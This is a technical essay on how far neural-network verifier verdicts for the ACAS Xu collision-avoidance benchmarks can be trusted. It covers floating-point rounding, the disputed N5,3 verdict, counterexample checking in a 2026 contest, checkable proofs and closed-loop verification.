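The "safe" verdicts on the ACAS Xu benchmarks are probably all correct, since several separately written programs now reach the same totals. But few of these verdicts are strict mathematical proofs, because verifiers calculate with rounded numbers and can contain bugs. Even a strict proof covers only one rule for one network, so it doesn't show that two aircraft will not collide.

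### What "exact" means

Path enumeration is exact in real arithmetic, where numbers have unlimited precision. Computers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to about seven significant digits in 32-bit format and about sixteen in 64-bit format. The linear programming solvers used by nnenum, NNV, Reluplex, Marabou and ERAN all round this way. Bak and colleagues did not account for rounding errors in nnenum, mostly because they lacked a solver that was both fast and protected against them.

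Wang and colleagues describe a neuron whose tiny output rounds to zero just before the next layer multiplies it by 1,000. A variation on their example produces a false verdict. Let x lie between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002, and let

h = ReLU(x + 1)

y = 1000(h − 1)

The rule is y ≤ 0.000015. In real arithmetic y equals 1000x, which reaches 0.00002, so the instance is unsafe. But in the 32-bit format the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012, so x + 1 rounds to exactly 1 for every x in the range, and y comes out as 0. A verifier that computed in this format and ignored rounding error would call the instance safe.

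Outward rounding means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Here it gives h a range of 1 to 1.00000012, and y a range of 0 to about 0.00012. That range contains the true outputs, so the verifier no longer claims a proof. It doesn't find the violation either, because running the network in the same format gives 0 at every input. Outward rounding has turned a wrong answer into no answer. (Symbolic intervals would avoid this particular loss by storing x and the constant separately, but their coefficients also need rounding.)

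Errors this small can change a verdict only if the margin is just as small. A linear programming solver can do more damage by wrongly reporting that a set is empty or that it doesn't reach the unsafe outputs, because the verifier then discards a whole path and any violation on it.

### What outward rounding covers

ReluVal rounds every interval and symbolic interval outward, using 32-bit numbers. Its "safe" verdicts depend only on these bounds, so in principle outward rounding protects them fully from rounding error. But rounding a coefficient up raises a symbolic upper bound only where the input it multiplies is positive. If the input is −1, changing the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the bound from −0.3 to −0.4. A sound program has to allow for this, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how ReluVal does.

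Neurify can round its bounds outward in the same way, but whether it does is less clear. Bak and colleagues say that some programs in the group containing ReluVal and Neurify are sound against rounding, but not which ones. Neurify also uses a linear program to decide whether a case could still contain a violation, and rounding the bounds outward doesn't protect that step from rounding errors. nnenum could round its zonotope check outward too, since the check is only a sum, but linear programs would still decide where to split and whether a path is safe.

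PyRAT, a newer verifier based on zonotopes, settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances in the 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues describe. Its developers claim that it is sound despite rounding errors when it runs on a CPU, but they don't make that claim for GPUs. The machine they chose for the contest had both.

Computers round their arithmetic, so the network a computer runs can also differ from the network as a mathematical function. In the example above, the network breaks the rule in real arithmetic but not in 32-bit arithmetic. The reverse can also happen, so a proof about real numbers holds on the aircraft's computer only if the margin is larger than that computer's rounding error.

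### The disagreement over N5,3

Rounding has caused at least one wrong verdict on these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues left N4,2 and N5,3 out of their comparison on property 2 because Reluplex reported false counterexamples for them, and they say that neither network has a real one. Bak and colleagues agree that N4,2 is safe but list N5,3 as unsafe. No other program in their comparison finished either network within ten minutes, so the comparison could not confirm or contradict nnenum's verdicts.

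The 2026 contest results strongly support the verdicts of Bak and colleagues, who found 135 safe instances and 45 unsafe ones on properties 1 to 4. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 add four safe instances, and properties 7 and 8 add two unsafe ones, for totals of 139 and 47. Ladner and colleagues credited five programs in the contest with exactly 139 proofs of safety and five with exactly 47 violations. Three programs were in both groups. If N5,3 were safe, the totals should be 140 and 46.

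If N5,3 is actually safe, Bak and colleagues must have wrongly called it unsafe and also wrongly called an unsafe instance safe. The obvious candidate for the second mistake is N4,2, but Wang and colleagues also report that N4,2 is safe.

This evidence is indirect because it relies on totals. The contest also gave full points to counterexamples whose outputs missed the unsafe set by at most 0.0001, so the totals alone don't show that N5,3 breaks the rule by a clear amount. Running the network on one of the counterexamples would settle the question.

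Wang and colleagues may still have been right that Reluplex's counterexample was false, since that would show only that one input obeys the rule, and other inputs may break it. Violations on N5,3 also seem to be rare, so a program that tests midpoints could easily miss them.

### Running the network on each counterexample

The simplest safeguard is to run the network on the reported input and check the output. This takes a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on how the verifier found the input. It is harder to decide how to treat near misses, where the output almost violates the property.

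Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance on all the constraints, including the input ranges. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the question. For example, the output of the two-neuron network from earlier sections never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. But a tolerance of 0.0001 would also allow the input (1.0001, 0), which gives an output of 2.0002. One verifier could then prove the rule y ≤ 2 while another reported this input as a counterexample, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

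In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region, and they computed its output themselves with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output broke the rule without any tolerance, the counterexample could prove another program's "safe" verdict wrong. A counterexample whose output fell short of breaking the rule by up to 0.0001 still earned points, but couldn't be used against another program's verdict. The organisers acknowledge that their own computation also rounds, so the result for a borderline input can depend on the software.

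These checks also catch ordinary programming errors. Agate, a new verifier, received 46 penalties on the ACAS Xu instances. Its developer says a last-minute bug in the code for processing counterexamples made the counterexamples invalid. nnenum received one penalty, probably for property 2 on N1,5, judging by the order of the results. The results table doesn't show whether nnenum wrongly called that instance safe or submitted an invalid counterexample.

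No such test exists for a "safe" verdict. SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports "safe" if the outputs it found obey the rule. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Yet SobolBox earned credit for 115 safe ACAS Xu instances, with no penalties. The organisers penalise a "safe" verdict only if another program produces a valid counterexample, so full credit means nobody has refuted the verdict.

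Networks with known violations can be used to test verifiers for this weakness. SoundnessBench, another benchmark in the 2026 contest, includes some problems with planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Two of the seven programs with results on it received a total of nine penalties, although neither received any on ACAS Xu. Again, the penalties could be for false "safe" verdicts or invalid counterexamples.

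### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can provide a stronger safeguard by writing out a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs for verifiers that solve linear programs and split on ReLUs. Each proof is a tree that records every split, with a short calculation for each final case showing that it contains no violation.

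The calculation uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. The verifier writes each case as a list of equations with zero on the right-hand side, plus a lower and an upper limit for every variable. It multiplies each equation by a number and adds the results. If the limits force the left-hand side of the sum to be negative, that side can't equal zero, so the case is impossible. The lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution.

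In the two-neuron example, the rule is y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier looks for a solution with y ≥ 2.5. Three cases are enough:

| Case | Combined equation | Largest possible left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ off | h₁ + h₂ − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | h₁ + h₂ − y = 0 | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| h₁ on, h₂ on | 2x₁ − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The table uses an upper bound of 2 on each neuron. This bound isn't one of the original limits, so the verifier has to derive it. For h₂, the input x₁ − x₂ is at most 2, so the ReLU's output is also at most 2. Isac and colleagues call such a step a bound tightening lemma, and each one needs its own entry in the proof.

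The checker only has to confirm that the splits cover every possibility and that the sums are right, and it can do the sums with exact fractions. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers, and if rounding makes them slightly wrong, the proof still works as long as the total stays below zero. Here the total is −0.5, and 0.5 is the rule's margin.

The main drawback of these proofs is their size. Verifiers derive many lemmas during a search and store them all, although the final proof may need only some of them. Isac and colleagues work backwards from each final case to find the lemmas it depends on, then look for dependencies they can remove. On average, their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. These savings are relative to the earlier, very large proofs,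 so we can't infer from them how long a proof for a hard ACAS Xu instance would be.

Path counts give some idea of how difficult a proof would be. A proof that followed nnenum's search on property 2 with N4,2 would need a separate calculation for each of 484,555 paths. It would also have to justify each case where nnenum treated a neuron as always on or always off.

If the verifier misreads the property, a checked proof can still be a proof of the wrong statement. The contest's original file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, had no precise definition. Ladner and colleagues report that each program needed its own code to read it, and that the programs differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared software for reading the files.

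### One decision is not a flight

Each property concerns a single decision by a single network, but in flight ACAS Xu makes these decisions repeatedly. Every turn changes the positions and headings that form the next input, and the previous advisory determines which network runs next.

A property that constrains single decisions, such as property 3, can guarantee little. Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and approaching head-on, but it allows any turn. A system could satisfy it at every step by alternating between left and right advisories, and the aircraft would continue roughly straight towards the intruder. The property's input region also covers only about one part in 40 million of the input space by volume. Volume is a crude measure of importance, but the other properties don't make up for this limited coverage. Only property 7 covers the whole space, and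 it applies to one network.

Proving that aircraft stay apart requires a model of how they move, with each advisory fed back into it. This is called closed-loop verification, and it is supported by NNV and by CORA, a verifier based on zonotopes. It is harder than verifying the network alone because any overestimate of the aircraft's possible positions after one step enlarges the next step's input set. An exact method avoids that error but has to follow the possible paths at every step. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express a property that uses the same network more than once, but version 2.0 can.

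### The networks and the original tables

Proofs about the networks don't automatically apply to the lookup tables they replaced, because the two often disagree where the table advises a turn. Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables. The results below are listed by each table's previous advisory, next to the verdicts on the networks.

| Property | Tables that break it | Networks that break it |
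|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right | none of 45 |
| 2 | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right | 39 of 45 |
| 3 and 4 | none | N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 |
| 5 | weak right, strong right | none (only N1,1 tested) |
| 7 | weak left, weak right | N1,9 (the only one tested) |
| 8 | none (only weak left tested) | N2,9 (the only one tested) |
| 6, 9 and 10 | none | none (one network each) |

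Properties 7 and 8 give the clearest evidence that training introduced new faults. N1,9 violates property 7, although the table for the same previous advisory satisfies it, and the same is true of N2,9 and property 8. Properties 3 and 4 may show this too, if the check on the tables included times of 60 seconds or more before loss of vertical separation. In that case, the violations on N1,7 to N1,9 are departures from the table, not simply reasonable advice for a distant threat.

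The results for properties 1 and 2 are harder to interpret. Both properties concern scores, but Boniol and colleagues checked a compressed version of the tables that stores only the chosen advisory, and it's unclear how they expressed the properties. They did confirm each violation they found against the original tables, and they ask whether the table or the property should count as correct when the two conflict.

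The table check also covers only grid points. Property 3 allows θ to vary by 0.12 radians, but 39 evenly spaced values around the circle would be about 0.17 radians apart, so at most one could fall inside that range. A verifier for the networks has to cover every value in the range.

One way to deal with the mismatch is to keep the parts of the table where a network is unreliable. Boniol and colleagues cite an estimate that this raises the storage for one table's networks from 0.5 MB to at least 65 MB. They instead replace the networks with binary decision diagrams, which reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. These take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table and reproduce every advisory at the grid points. Checking a property on them uses only true-or-false logic, so rounding can't affect the verdict. But the diagrams don't store the scores, so they can't yet handle encounters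 with several intruders, where ACAS Xu must combine the scores for all of them.
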